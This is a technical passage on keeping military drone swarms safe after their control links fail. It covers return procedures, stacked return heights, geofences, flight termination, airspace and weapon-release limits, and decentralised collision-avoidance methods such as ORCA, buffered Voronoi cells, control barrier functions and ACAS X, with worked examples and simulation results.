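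Wind caused this accident, and the connections were lost late in it, so it is weak evidence of how often link loss leads to collisions. It does show that holding is safe only if the drone can hold its position. The report also warns that recalling the whole swarm would probably cause several collisions, so pilots of this model were supposed to use the return command for individual drones or small groups.

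A British test of 638 drones had a better outcome. CHIRP, an aviation safety charity, summarises the accident-investigation report in *Collision during swarming*. After the swarm had finished its display and returned to its grid, several drones flew out of formation. The pilot ordered a hold and then a second return, but the same drones strayed again during the descent. Because the batteries were running down, the swarm then landed in order of altitude. Three drones had broken arms. However, the pilot had a working link throughout. Without one, the software would have had to detect the stray drones and plan the same recovery.

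Drone-show software now offers a coordinated return for this kind of emergency. In Skybrush's *Plan collective RTH* (return to home), users calculate return plans for the whole swarm before the flight, so that they can cancel a show at any point. Skybrush's *Collective RTH* divides the return into three phases. The ground station first sends every drone a message that a return is coming, while the show continues. The drones then slow to a stop together along their planned paths, which keeps the planned gaps between them, and then fly home. A military swarm could use the same idea, but the first message has to reach every drone, and with the control link down, the inter-vehicle link would have to carry it.

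Landing or crashing in an empty place is not always safe. Ryan (2024) treats the return function of a mine-inspection drone as needing its own safety assurance. If that drone crashed in an unpopulated part of the mine, its battery could ignite methane or coal dust. A military equivalent would be a drone coming down in an ammunition area.

### Eight aircraft and one landing point

Suppose eight multicopters are searching a field 1 kilometre from their launch point. They are flying in a line, 100 metres apart and 40 metres up, when a jammer cuts all eight control links. They use PX4's standard return settings, can't receive each other's signals, and have no onboard collision avoidance.

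According to PX4's *Return Mode (Multicopter)*, each drone first climbs to 60 metres, then flies at that height by the shortest route to the nearest safe landing point and lands. A drone already above 60 metres would stay at its own height, but all eight start below that, so they all level off at 60 metres and head for the same spot.

The two drones in the middle of the line start at equal distances from home and stay equally far from it as they return. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to the distance left: 100 metres at the start, 10 metres with 100 metres to go, and 1 metre with 10 metres to go. At 10 metres per second, the two outermost drones arrive only six seconds later. A descent from 60 metres at 1 metre per second takes a minute, so all eight would need the same column of air at once. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* gives a lower default return height of 15 metres, so drones that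 had been flying at various heights above that would stay separated on the way home but still come down on one point.

The usual remedy is to give each drone its own return height. To find how far apart the heights must be, let *e* be the largest error in a drone's measured height. Let *o* be the furthest it strays when it levels off or meets a gust, and *g* the smallest gap that planners will accept between two drones. In the worst case, the upper drone is too low by *e + o* and the one beneath it is too high by the same amount. The spacing *s* must therefore be at least:

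*s = 2(e + o) + g*

With a height error of 4 metres, an overshoot of 2 metres and a gap of 3 metres, *s* is 15 metres. Eight layers have seven spaces between them, so the stack is 7 × 15 = 105 metres tall. If the lowest drone is at 30 metres, the highest is at 135 metres, which would have broken the 120-metre limit on the Docklands show.

The errors in this example are illustrative, but a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School used the same spacing in practice. *Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes the team's flight of 50 small aircraft in slots 15 metres apart, a gap that allowed for uncertainty in satellite measurements of height.

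An error that every drone shares does less harm, because it shifts the whole stack up or down without closing the gaps. A change in air pressure since take-off has this effect. Mixing two kinds of height measurement in one stack is much riskier. ArduPilot suggests a margin of 200 metres for an aircraft whose barometer has failed and which has to use satellite height to stay under a pressure-based ceiling. That is nearly twice the height of the eight-drone stack.

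The drones should climb to their layers before they start for home, while they are still 100 metres apart. Once they arrive, they have to wait and come down one at a time, lowest first. They also need touchdown spots a few metres apart, or the second drone will land on top of the first.

The drones need a shared clock to time their waits. If each drone counts from the moment its own link failed, the counts could differ by minutes when a hill cuts the drones off one after another. Planners could instead have the landings begin at the next ten-minute mark of satellite time. Two drones that lost contact on either side of a mark would still have different start times, so the drones should use the inter-vehicle link, if it is working, to set a common one.

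Larger swarms quickly run out of height and battery:

| Aircraft | Height of one stack with 15 m spacing | Time to land one by one at 60 s each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 105 m | 8 min |
| 25 | 360 m | 25 min |
| 50 | 735 m | 50 min |
| 100 | 1,485 m | 100 min |

A single stack of 100 aircraft would reach well into the airspace that crewed aircraft use. The last aircraft to land would need 100 minutes of battery, and the ones that Chung and colleagues flew had about 50. With time slots, ten aircraft can return while the other 90 hold over the search area, which keeps the stack to 135 metres, but the queue takes just as long. Ten landing points, each with a stack of ten, reduce the height to 135 metres and the time to ten minutes, but they need ten clear sites far enough apart that the stacks don't interfere with each other.

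Chung and colleagues split their 50 aircraft into two side-by-side stacks of 25, each with its own location for failsafes. All the aircraft landed one after another at a common location. Launching them took just over 28 minutes, which left less than ten minutes with all 50 in the air. One aircraft began to behave abnormally during the launch, and the team took it out of the stack and landed it manually, which would not have been possible if the radio links had failed.

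### Geofences and room to stop

Return heights and landing slots make the contingency action safer. An authority can also reduce what the developer has to prove by limiting where the swarm flies, how many aircraft it has and how long it stays up. The developer's safety argument then depends on those limits, so the authority has to consider how each could fail.

A geofence is a boundary, stored on the vehicle, that the vehicle's software must not let it cross. It is meant to stop a swarm from straying towards a town or an air route. In PX4, however, the standard geofence triggers an action only after the drone has crossed it. The development version adds an inner fence, off by default, where the drone can hold or turn back before it reaches the outer one.

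The distance between the two fences has to cover the drone's stopping distance. For a multicopter with speed *v* and deceleration *a*, PX4's formula is *v²/2a*. At 15 metres per second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that is 37.5 metres. A one-second delay before braking adds 15 metres and a position error might add 5, so 60 metres would be a reasonable margin before any allowance for a tailwind. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so the distance between its fences has to be at least the radius of its holding circle.

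On a range 500 metres square, a 60-metre margin along each side takes up 42 per cent of the area. PX4 does not check that the margin is wide enough, and it has no inner fence for maximum altitude.

The double fence comes from SORA, a civil method that many countries use to assess the risk of drone operations. A drone that leaves the inner volume follows a contingency procedure, such as holding. If it leaves the outer volume, it follows an emergency procedure, which usually means ending the flight. Armed forces can adopt this kind of containment along with civil autopilots. The Naval Postgraduate School's swarm, for example, used the geofence that came with its open-source software.

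People also have to stay some distance outside the outer fence, because a drone whose motors stop there keeps moving as it falls. From 122 metres, the fall takes about five seconds. The Docklands operator's table required 70 metres of clear space for a drone at that height, assuming full speed and a tailwind at the permitted limit. The pilot measured 62 metres from the edge of the show to a public jetty and put the fence 8 to 15 metres outside the show, which left only 47 to 54 metres between the fence and the jetty. ATSB investigators calculated that a tailwind of twice the limit would have required more than 100 metres.

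A geofence depends on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so false position signals can defeat it. A geofence can also cause collisions in a swarm. The Docklands drones automatically turned back when they crossed theirs, which could send a stray drone into the rest of the swarm. If the stored response is to hold position instead, the first drone in a line flying towards the fence stops in front of the second.

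### Flight termination

Flight termination is a last resort for an aircraft that has left its permitted area. The system deliberately ends the flight, for example by stopping the motors or opening a parachute. This prevents a long fly-away, but it sacrifices the aircraft and poses some risk to anyone underneath.

In ArduPilot's fixed-wing version, the throttle shuts off and the control surfaces move to their limits, so the aircraft spins into the ground. It can't recover once this begins. The developers wrote the feature for the Outback Challenge, a competition whose rules prioritize staying inside the permitted airspace over saving the aircraft.

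The termination system should not depend on the equipment whose failure it is meant to handle. ArduPilot uses a second processor, which ends the flight if it loses contact with the main one. This covers a crash in the flight software, but it would not help if the main processor kept running with the wrong position, because the aircraft would seem to be inside its fence. A fully independent system would need its own power supply, processor and source of position, which is a lot to add to a two-kilogram drone.

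Termination can also fail because nobody has turned it on. PX4 disables it by default. ArduPilot sends a termination message without terminating the flight, unless the owner has set one parameter to 42 or 43. The message alone is useful in a test flight, but an authority should check the setting on every aircraft before relying on termination.

Jamming makes it hard to choose what should trigger flight termination. A jammer can block a termination command sent by radio, but it can also bring down the swarm if the aircraft terminate whenever a signal stops. ArduPilot has an intermediate option, which terminates the flight only if the aircraft has lost both its control link and its satellite position. That is sensible for one aircraft in a competition, but in a war a jammer could block both, and with the default timers every aircraft within its range would crash after about ten seconds.

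### Limits on numbers, airspace and time

Halving the number of aircraft reduces the collision risk by more than half, because the risk depends on the number of pairs. A civil method for estimating it, the gas model, treats aircraft like molecules moving at random. The expected number of collisions is:

*C = [n(n − 1)/2] × (πr²v/V) × t*

*n* is the number of aircraft, *r* is how close two centres must come for a collision, *v* is the average closing speed, *V* is the volume of airspace and *t* is the time. Eight drones with a wingspan of 1.5 metres, closing at 20 metres per second in a block 2 kilometres square and 100 metres deep, have about a 0.6 per cent chance of a collision in ten minutes. With 100 drones in the same block, the expected number of collisions in that time is about one.

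The model assumes that the aircraft do not try to avoid each other, so it gives a baseline that the avoidance software ought to beat. It underestimates the collision risk at a shared landing point, where the aircraft converge. Clustering can also make a cap on numbers ineffective, because eight aircraft may all be in one corner of a large block even though their average density is low. An authority should therefore limit local density as well, for example by setting a minimum distance between neighbours. Both limits reduce the swarm's search speed and its ability to overwhelm defences.

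Segregated airspace, which authorities close to other users, removes most of the risk to other traffic. It fails if the swarm leaves the area or another aircraft enters it. It also restricts the swarm to flying where and when the closure applies. At Docklands, the operator asked to postpone a 15-minute harbour closure because of the wind forecast, and said that the harbour authority had refused. The investigators found that the pilot was probably under pressure to go ahead with the show.

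Outside segregated airspace, a military drone that can't detect other traffic may have to fly less direct routes and take extra precautions. In extreme cases, according to DASA, it may be allowed to fly only under "due regard" rules, which make the military operator responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft.

An altitude band separates the swarm from crewed aircraft flying above it, but it also limits the height of the return stack. A band from 30 to 120 metres holds seven layers 15 metres apart, so the eight aircraft in the earlier example would need a second landing point. Low-flying helicopters may still enter the band. The swarm's aircraft may also place the band at different heights. Near sea level, an error of one millibar in the reference pressure shifts a barometric height by about 8 metres, so an aircraft whose setting is two millibars out is in the wrong layer.

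A time limit reduces exposure, because the expected number of collisions in the gas model rises in proportion to time. It also limits how long any outage can last. PX4 can send a drone home after a maximum flight time, but this is off by default. If eight drones take off together with the same limit, they all turn for home together, which recreates the shared-return problem even without jamming. Staggered limits would prevent this.

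The battery reserve also needs to cover time spent waiting for other aircraft. PX4 can start a return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home and land, plus a margin that the user sets, but the calculation doesn't include this wait. In the eight-drone example, the last drone needs about seven extra minutes in its margin, or it may have to land out of turn.

### No weapon release without a link

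An authority can also forbid an armed swarm from releasing weapons while it is out of contact. This removes the risk that a drone attacks after circumstances have changed and nobody can call it off. But it also prevents the swarm from attacking in heavily jammed areas, where a commander may most want to use it.

The ban could fail if a drone acts on an old or corrupted command. DASA therefore asks designers to consider additional, independent safety interlocks on weapon release in case the link is unavailable, slow or corrupted. The ban can also make a return more dangerous, because a drone that hasn't released its weapon brings it back to the launch crew. An armed drone should have a separate landing point away from people, and its weapon should remain safe after a hard landing or a collision.

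### The military objection to returning or landing

In a war, the ordinary civil responses could help the enemy. A drone that flies straight home shows anyone watching the direction of the launch site, and eight drones returning from different places would show its location, because their paths cross there. An enemy could jam the link to make this happen. If the drones land where they are, the enemy may capture them, along with their radio keys, software and stored home positions. Crashing them doesn't reliably prevent capture, as divers recovered 236 of the 427 drones that fell into the water at Docklands.

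The objection is a strong argument against using the launch site as the return point. Both autopilots can already send multicopters to other locations, called rally points, and planners could place several a few kilometres from the launch crew. This would also reduce crowding at each landing point. However, the force would have to send people to collect the drones, and the enemy might find them there. Routes with a turn or two would make the launch site harder to locate, but they use more battery, and planners would have to check them for crossings.

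Continuing the mission keeps the aircraft on their planned paths and, for now, avoids exposing the launch site. With a time limit, it is probably the best first response for a swarm that has a working inter-vehicle link and a collision-checked plan. After perhaps ten minutes without contact, the aircraft could go to their separate rally points in a set order. Continuing the mission is less suitable for peacetime training near towns or air routes, where nobody could warn the swarm about an approaching helicopter. There, it would usually be better for the aircraft to hold inside a closed area and then land in sequence.

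A force could reasonably keep one set of responses for training and another for combat. The authority would need evidence for both, because testing the training settings would reveal very little about how the swarm would behave with the combat settings. Someone would also have to confirm before each launch that all the aircraft had the same set. If six drones held their positions and two flew home, the two could collide with the others.

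## Keeping aircraft apart without a central controller

When the control link is down, no ground computer can plan movements for the whole swarm, so each aircraft has to choose its own from what it knows about the others. Two drones flying home through six that are holding position can avoid them all if every drone runs its own collision-avoidance software. Several well-studied methods exist for this, some with a mathematical proof that no collision will happen. The most important condition in these proofs is that neighbouring aircraft are reacting too, and a failing radio network can break it.

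### How an aircraft locates its neighbours

An aircraft can get a neighbour's position from the neighbour's broadcasts or from its own sensors. Airliners regularly broadcast their satellite-derived position and other data through a system called ADS-B, and swarm members do much the same over the inter-vehicle link. Broadcasts work in cloud and can include speed and plans, but they reveal the swarm to anyone listening and pass on any error in the sender's navigation. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that airliners must check an ADS-B position by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before using it to avoid a collision.

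Onboard sensors can detect a neighbouring aircraft without its cooperation. Kuru, Pinder and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward collision-free trajectory for autonomous and pilot-controlled unmanned aerial vehicles* that cameras are light and cheap but work poorly in bad weather and measure distance poorly. Radar and laser rangefinders measure distance well, but they cost more, weigh more and have a limited range and field of view. A small drone may have room for only one of these sensors, facing forward, so it would not detect a neighbour approaching from behind.

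With either source, the information is already old when the aircraft acts on it, and the gap has shrunk by the closing speed multiplied by the age of the message. Two drones flying at each other at 15 metres per second close at 30 metres per second, so a gap reported half a second ago is now 15 metres smaller. If the drones report once a second and one message goes missing, the newest report can be almost two seconds old, and the gap may have shrunk by 60 metres.

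Software can recover most of this loss by assuming the neighbour has kept its reported speed and heading. The remaining error comes from any manoeuvre since the report and can reach *½at²*, where *a* is the neighbour's acceleration and *t* is the report's age. At 3 metres per second squared, that is 0.4 metres after half a second, 6 metres after two seconds and 37.5 metres after five. Drones can also exchange reachable sets, which contain every position a neighbour could have reached.

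### The smallest safe gap

Suppose two multicopters are flying straight at each other and both brake as soon as they can. Let *c* be their closing speed and *a* the deceleration of each. *T* is the age of the newest report plus the time before the brakes take effect, *r* is the radius of each aircraft and *e* is the largest error in each one's position. The gap first shrinks by *cT*. The drones then slow relative to each other at 2*a*, which uses up another *c²/4a*. When they stop, there must still be room for both bodies and both errors. The distance between their centres when the report was sent must therefore be at least:

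*d = 2r + 2e + cT + c²/4a*

The table uses a radius of 0.5 metres, an error of 2 metres and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. It does not extrapolate from the neighbour's last reported speed.

| Situation | Closing speed | *T* | Lost to delay | Lost to braking | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, slightly different speeds | 2 m/s | 0.7 s | 1.4 m | 0.3 m | 7 m |
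| Head-on at 5 m/s each | 10 m/s | 0.7 s | 7 m | 8 m | 20 m |
| Head-on at 15 m/s each | 30 m/s | 0.7 s | 21 m | 75 m | 101 m |
| Head-on at 15 m/s each, with a report 2 s older | 30 m/s | 2.7 s | 81 m | 75 m | 161 m |

A swarm can fly in close formation because its members have nearly the same velocity. If a badly chosen response to link loss makes one of them turn back, that spacing immediately becomes dangerous.

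The formula also assumes that both drones brake. If only one does, it ends up stationary in the other's path, and no gap is large enough. Moving sideways is often better. A drone that accelerates sideways at 3 metres per second squared needs 1.8 seconds to move 5 metres, so in the third case it could get clear on its own from about 76 metres away. If both drones move in opposite directions, 60 metres is enough. If they both dodge to the same side, they gain no separation, so aircraft without a central controller need a rule that prevents this.

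### Reciprocal velocity obstacles

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Jur van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, gives both aircraft the same way to choose a side and split the work. For drone A with a neighbour B, it works like this:

1. A subtracts B's velocity from its own to get their relative velocity.
2. It finds every relative velocity that would bring the two within their combined safety radius during the next few seconds. Drawn on paper, this "velocity obstacle" is a cone with its tip cut off.
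3. If the present relative velocity is inside the cone, A calculates *u*, the smallest change that would move it to the edge.
4. A makes at least half of that change and relies on B to make the other half.

If *w* is A's present velocity and *n* is the direction pointing straight out of the cone at the nearest edge, A may choose any new velocity *v* for which:

*(v − w − u/2) · n ≥ 0*

Each neighbour adds one such condition. Aircraft A then picks the permitted velocity closest to the one its mission calls for. Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora (2022) note in *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* that this calculation is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

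For example, suppose aircraft A is flying east at 10 metres per second. Aircraft B is 60 metres ahead and 3 metres to the north, flying west at the same speed. Their centres should stay at least 5 metres apart to allow for the size of both aircraft and the errors in their positions. On their present courses, they will pass in three seconds with their centres only 3 metres apart. To gain another 2 metres in that time, they must move apart sideways at 0.67 metres per second. A therefore drifts south at 0.33 metres per second, B drifts north at the same rate, and neither has to slow down noticeably.

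If every aircraft finds a permitted velocity and can switch to it instantly, no two will collide within the chosen number of seconds. Real drones take time to change velocity, so designers add a margin. When many aircraft are close together, the conditions can rule out every velocity. ORCA then uses the velocity that violates them least, but can no longer guarantee that the aircraft won't collide.

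ORCA also needs each neighbour's velocity, which is easy to broadcast but hard to measure. If a sensor takes two position readings half a second apart, each off by up to half a metre, the resulting velocity can be wrong by 2 metres per second. That error is six times the correction A had to make in the example, so the software has to smooth the readings, which adds delay.

### Buffered Voronoi cells

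Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells*, avoid this problem with a method that needs only relative positions. An aircraft's Voronoi cell is the region that is closer to it than to any of its neighbours. Each aircraft shrinks its cell by a buffer and plans a path that stays inside. If *m* is the midpoint between A and B, *k* is the direction from B to A and *s* is the buffer, A may move to a point *x* only if:

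*(x − m) · k ≥ s*

B applies the same rule from the other side. The two cells can't overlap, and a buffer of *s* on each side of the midpoint keeps the aircraft at least 2*s* apart. Zhou and colleagues proved this for vehicles that can change velocity instantly.

A and B start 60 metres apart, so the boundary midway between them is 30 metres from each. With a 2.5-metre buffer, each drone may advance 27.5 metres towards the other, so at first neither reacts. Because a real drone can't stop instantly, Zhu and colleagues enlarge the buffer by the stopping distance, *v²/2a*, which is 16.7 metres here. Both drones therefore start braking when they are 38 metres apart, about 1.1 seconds into the encounter. The boundary is tilted because B is slightly to the north, and each drone slides along it to its own right until they have passed.

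ORCA resolved the same encounter with a barely visible sideways movement, while the Voronoi method brought both drones nearly to a halt. The Voronoi rule does not use the neighbour's velocity, so it treats approaching and departing neighbours alike. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop at a boundary, so they would need a version that plans turns.

Zhu and colleagues describe the extra stopping distance as a heuristic, so the original proof doesn't carry over to drones that need time to brake. Zhou and colleagues extended the method to quadcopters and ran more than 70 trials with five of them, but they used a motion-capture system, which measures positions far more accurately than a drone could in the field.

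The buffer also has to cover errors in position. In one simulation by Zhu and colleagues, 32 robots with a radius of 20 centimetres crossed a circle to the opposite side. Each robot's estimate of its own position was typically off by 4 centimetres, and its estimates of its neighbours' positions by 6 centimetres. With only 2 centimetres of extra buffer, an average of 28 per cent of the robots collided. With 20 centimetres, none did, but they took longer routes. A buffer calculated from the actual errors also prevented collisions, and the average route was 10 per cent shorter than with the 20-centimetre buffer.

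That calculated buffer depends on how high a collision probability the designer will accept. In further simulations, accepted probabilities from 5 to 20 per cent produced no collisions, but at 30 per cent, an average of 69 per cent of the robots collided in one 32-robot scenario. Because a small change could have a large effect, an authority should ask for results on both sides of the chosen setting.

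### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function includes braking distance from the start. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, measure how much room two robots have left with:

*h = √[2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)] − c*

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the maximum accelerations of the two aircraft, *d* is the distance between them, *D* is the distance they must keep and *c* is their closing speed. The square root is the fastest closing speed from which they could stop closing in time. If each can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and *D* is 5 metres, the limit is 30 metres per second at a distance of 80 metres, 13 at 20 metres and zero at 5 metres. As long as *h* is not negative, the pair can still avoid each other.

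The software then limits how fast *h* may fall:

*dh/dt ≥ −γh³*

The limit gets tighter as *h* approaches zero, so a pair that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. The constant *γ* determines how late a robot reacts. At each step, a filter takes the acceleration commanded by the mission software and finds the closest one that satisfies this condition for every neighbour. If no other robot is near, the command passes through unchanged. This design is attractive for certification because engineers can add the filter to existing mission software and analyse it separately.

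Each robot needs to know its neighbours' relative positions and velocities, and its own acceleration limit. A swarm that starts safe is guaranteed to stay safe if every robot satisfies all its conditions. Wang and colleagues warn that in crowded situations these conditions may conflict and leave no solution. They designed the function to pull robots back towards safety after a violation, though a collision may already have happened by then.

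Their experiment used four ground robots of two kinds, tracked by motion capture, and the proof assumes two-dimensional movement with no delay. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) extends the method to errors in measurement and motion, assuming only that the errors have some maximum size, and tests it in simulation.

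### The ACAS X tables

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that aviation bodies have accepted as an international standard. ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS on airliners, ACAS Xu is for large uncrewed aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for small ones. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) notes that sXu adds vehicle-to-vehicle surveillance for a future radio link that small drones could use to query each other and coordinate.

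ACAS X does most of its calculation before the flight. Katz and colleagues explain the steps:

1. Engineers divide all possible encounters into a finite set of states. For horizontal manoeuvres, a state consists of the range, the bearing, the relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's previous advice.
2. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to every other one after each possible manoeuvre. It assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random.
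3. Engineers set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert.
4. A computer works backwards from the moment of collision and stores the expected value of every manoeuvre in every state.
5. In flight, the system looks up its present state and picks the manoeuvre with the best value. Because its sensors are inexact, it averages over the states that the aircraft might be in.

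With *R* for the reward (a penalty is a negative reward) and *P* for the probability of the next state *s′*, the stored value of manoeuvre *a* in state *s* is:

*Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)*

The sum covers every next state, and the maximum is over the manoeuvres *a′* available in that state. For horizontal conflicts, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists five choices: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict".

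Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 50 to an alert. If flying straight on has a 1 per cent chance of a collision and turning left 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 100 for flying straight and 60 for turning (10 for the collision risk plus 50 for the alert), so the system advises a turn. If the chances are 0.3 and 0.03 per cent, the expected penalties are 30 and 53, so it issues no alert.

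The safety case for ACAS X is based on large numbers of simulated encounters and on flight tests, which do not prove that collisions are impossible. The system's tables include states in which a collision is imminent but it gives no advice, because no manoeuvre would help. Some engineers have compressed the tables into neural networks, which then need separate proofs.

In close formation, the system would give alarms almost constantly. Kuru and colleagues cite definitions for small, slow drones that count passing within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet vertically as a near-collision. To be "well clear", drones must be at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) apart horizontally or 250 feet apart vertically. The eight drones searching a field in a line, 100 metres apart at one height, would have seven pairs in a near-collision even when flying as planned. Of their 28 pairs, only the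 two drones at the ends would be well clear of each other.

A version for swarms could use smaller distances, but this would only partly solve the problem. A neighbour 100 metres away that turned inwards at 2 metres per second squared would arrive in ten seconds, well within the last minute before impact that collision avoidance mainly deals with. The model allows for random manoeuvres, so a neighbour on a planned parallel course would still look like a threat. TCAS, which uses simpler rules, already gives many nuisance alerts in crowded airspace around airports, where pilots keep apart by sight.

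The advice could also be of little use. With several intruders, ACAS X rates each manoeuvre by its result against the worst-placed intruder and picks the manoeuvre with the best rating. Katz and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with an intruder at the same distance on each side, a position most drones in a line are always in. Turning either way is equally bad, so the system advises no manoeuvre.

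Most existing avoidance systems need special sensors that are hard to fit on small drones, according to *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), which presents a camera-based alternative. Dense traffic also requires a finer choice of manoeuvres, which could make ACAS X's tables prohibitively large. ACAS X is therefore better suited to keeping a swarm away from a passing helicopter than to keeping the swarm's members apart. A developer could switch off alerts between members and use another method to separate them, but the system would then have to recognise every member reliably.

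### When one aircraft stops receiving

Suppose drones A and B are 60 metres apart when B's receiver fails, and B has no sensor that can detect A. B still transmits, so A detects no fault. B's software drops A from its list of neighbours, and B flies straight on.

Under ORCA, drone A makes only half of the correction needed to avoid drone B, even if B doesn't make the other half. If A never recalculated, the two would pass 4 metres apart instead of 5. If A recalculates once a second, it makes half of the remaining correction each time, and they pass about 4.75 metres apart. With ten updates a second, the shortfall would almost disappear. However, ORCA's safety proof no longer applies, because it assumes that both drones make their half of the correction. B might also turn towards A to avoid a third drone, and A would have to compensate for that too.

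The result is worse with Voronoi cells. A starts braking when it is 38 metres from B, which leaves enough room only if B brakes too. B reaches A 2.3 seconds later, while A is still moving. If A only brakes, they pass 3 metres apart and could touch, because each aircraft's position may be off by up to 2 metres. The proof fails because B has entered A's cell. A camera on B could prevent this without a radio, since the method needs only positions.

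The barrier function depends on both drones in the same way. In this encounter, *h* reaches zero at 38 metres, assuming both can brake. If engineers set B's braking to zero in the formula, *h* reaches zero at 72 metres, and A has to make all the avoiding manoeuvres, which may include backing away.

ACAS X loses the least when aircraft cannot coordinate, because its model does not depend on the other aircraft cooperating. When both aircraft have the system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not turn left". Without that message, each can still use its own table. Katz and colleagues report estimates that the older TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond.

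ORCA and the barrier function could have a similar fallback if drone A knew that drone B could not receive its broadcasts. Each drone could broadcast a list of the neighbours it has heard from recently, which takes eight bits for a swarm of eight. If A is missing from B's list, A should make the whole correction itself. Certification tests should include this one-way failure, since a test that cuts the link in both directions would miss it.

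### Neighbours with different software

A drone that receives every message can still break the guarantee if it follows a different avoidance rule from its neighbours. An ORCA drone would make half of the correction and leave the rest to a Voronoi drone, which makes none until it reaches its own boundary. Two ORCA drones can also make mismatched corrections if their safety radii differ, because each calculates a different correction and makes half of its own. The Pentagon's July 2025 memo calls for software updates within hours, so drones in one swarm could easily take off with different versions.

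Wang and colleagues proved that two robots with different values of *γ* remain safe, and that the one with the lower value gives way. They also proved that a robot can safely underestimate how hard its neighbour can brake, but the proof doesn't cover an overestimate. If robot A assumes that robot B can brake at 6 metres per second squared when it can only manage 3, A will allow a closing speed of 37 metres per second at 80 metres, although the safe limit is 30. A heavier payload or a weak battery could cause this error without any change in the software.

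Civil aviation standardises how collision avoidance systems coordinate and leaves the rest of their design open. TCAS and ACAS X choose manoeuvres in completely different ways but exchange the same messages, because they will share airspace for years. Vertical coordination is simple, since one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Horizontal coordination depends on the geometry, because aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while in an overtaking encounter they should turn opposite ways. In ACAS Xu, the aircraft leading the coordination looks up the correct message in a second table, so the two don't have to judge the geometry separately.

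A shared rule still fails if one aircraft doesn't follow it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of conflicting advice from TCAS. TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would follow its advice, and it had no good way to handle an aircraft that didn't.

For a mixed swarm, an authority could require one common separation message and test every pairing of software versions that may fly together. A simpler and safer rule would prevent drones from taking off together if their software versions or settings differ, but a late update to one drone could then ground the whole group.

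### Deadlock

Avoidance software can also keep aircraft apart but stop them from reaching their destinations. If A and B had met head-on with no sideways offset, the Voronoi boundary would have been perpendicular to their path. Both would have stopped 5 metres apart, and the software would not have steered either one left or right. Wang and colleagues found that their robots sometimes got stuck this way when several had conflicting goals. The safety guarantee still held, but the robots could not finish their tasks.

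Deadlock is more serious after link loss, because no operator can tell one drone to back off and the batteries keep draining. A shared landing point is a likely place for it. Eight drones heading for one spot will form a ring around it, each blocking the others, unless they also have a landing sequence.

Designers usually break a deadlock with a deliberate asymmetry, such as having every drone pass on the right or giving some drones a higher *γ* so that the others make way. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (Horaira, 2026) uses a timer. A simulated drone that stays blocked for more than six time steps adds a sideways movement for the next 14. The sideways command still passes through the separation filter, so breaking the deadlock doesn't override collision avoidance.

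### Horaira's simulations of silent failures

Horaira's study tests buffered Voronoi cells in a swarm whose members disappear without warning. The simulated drones, usually 34 but up to 300, form a picture with no central planner and no count of how many others are flying. In the hardest setting, half of all radio messages fail to arrive.

Each drone claims a place in the picture by radio and must keep renewing the claim or it fades, so the place of a lost drone eventually becomes free. After Horaira removed half the swarm at normal difficulty, the survivors restored 90 per cent of the most important part of the picture within 400 time steps in 96 per cent of runs. An old claim took about 79 steps to fade. If claims faded faster, the repair would speed up, but drones with poor radios would then seem dead to their neighbours.

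Each drone senses the positions of nearby drones and passes every movement through a Voronoi filter, so separation doesn't depend on these messages. A lost message can send two drones to the same place, but the filter stops them from colliding there. In one comparison, all 720 runs without the filter ended in collisions and none did with it, though the filtered drones took 14 to 23 per cent longer to form the picture.

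Horaira also proved that the drones can't collide, whatever the pattern of losses and arrivals, if they start far enough apart and each drone's filter finds a point inside its safety cell at every step. Across all the experiments, however, Horaira's controller produced overlaps in 5 of 21,088 runs.

The overlaps don't contradict the proof, because its second condition had failed in all five runs. This can happen even when every drone follows the rules:

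1. A drone has a radius of 1 unit, and random disturbances can push it up to 0.14 units off course. The filter therefore uses a buffer of 1.14 and sends any two neighbours to points at least 2.28 units apart.
2. Disturbances can then bring their centres as close as 2.00 units. They haven't collided, so the proof has held for this step.
3. Each drone is now outside its own shrunken cell and has to back away. In open space it can.
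4. In a jam, a third drone may be right behind it. No point is then far enough from both neighbours, so the cell is empty.
5. The filter falls back on the least bad move it can find, and the proof doesn't cover the result.

Four of the five runs were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones, with thousands of these fallbacks. The fifth had only 34 drones but four times the normal disturbance. Horaira replayed it and found that a fallback occurred at the exact step of the overlap. All five overlaps lasted one or two steps and measured at most 0.015 units, or about 4 millimetres for a drone with a radius of 25 centimetres.

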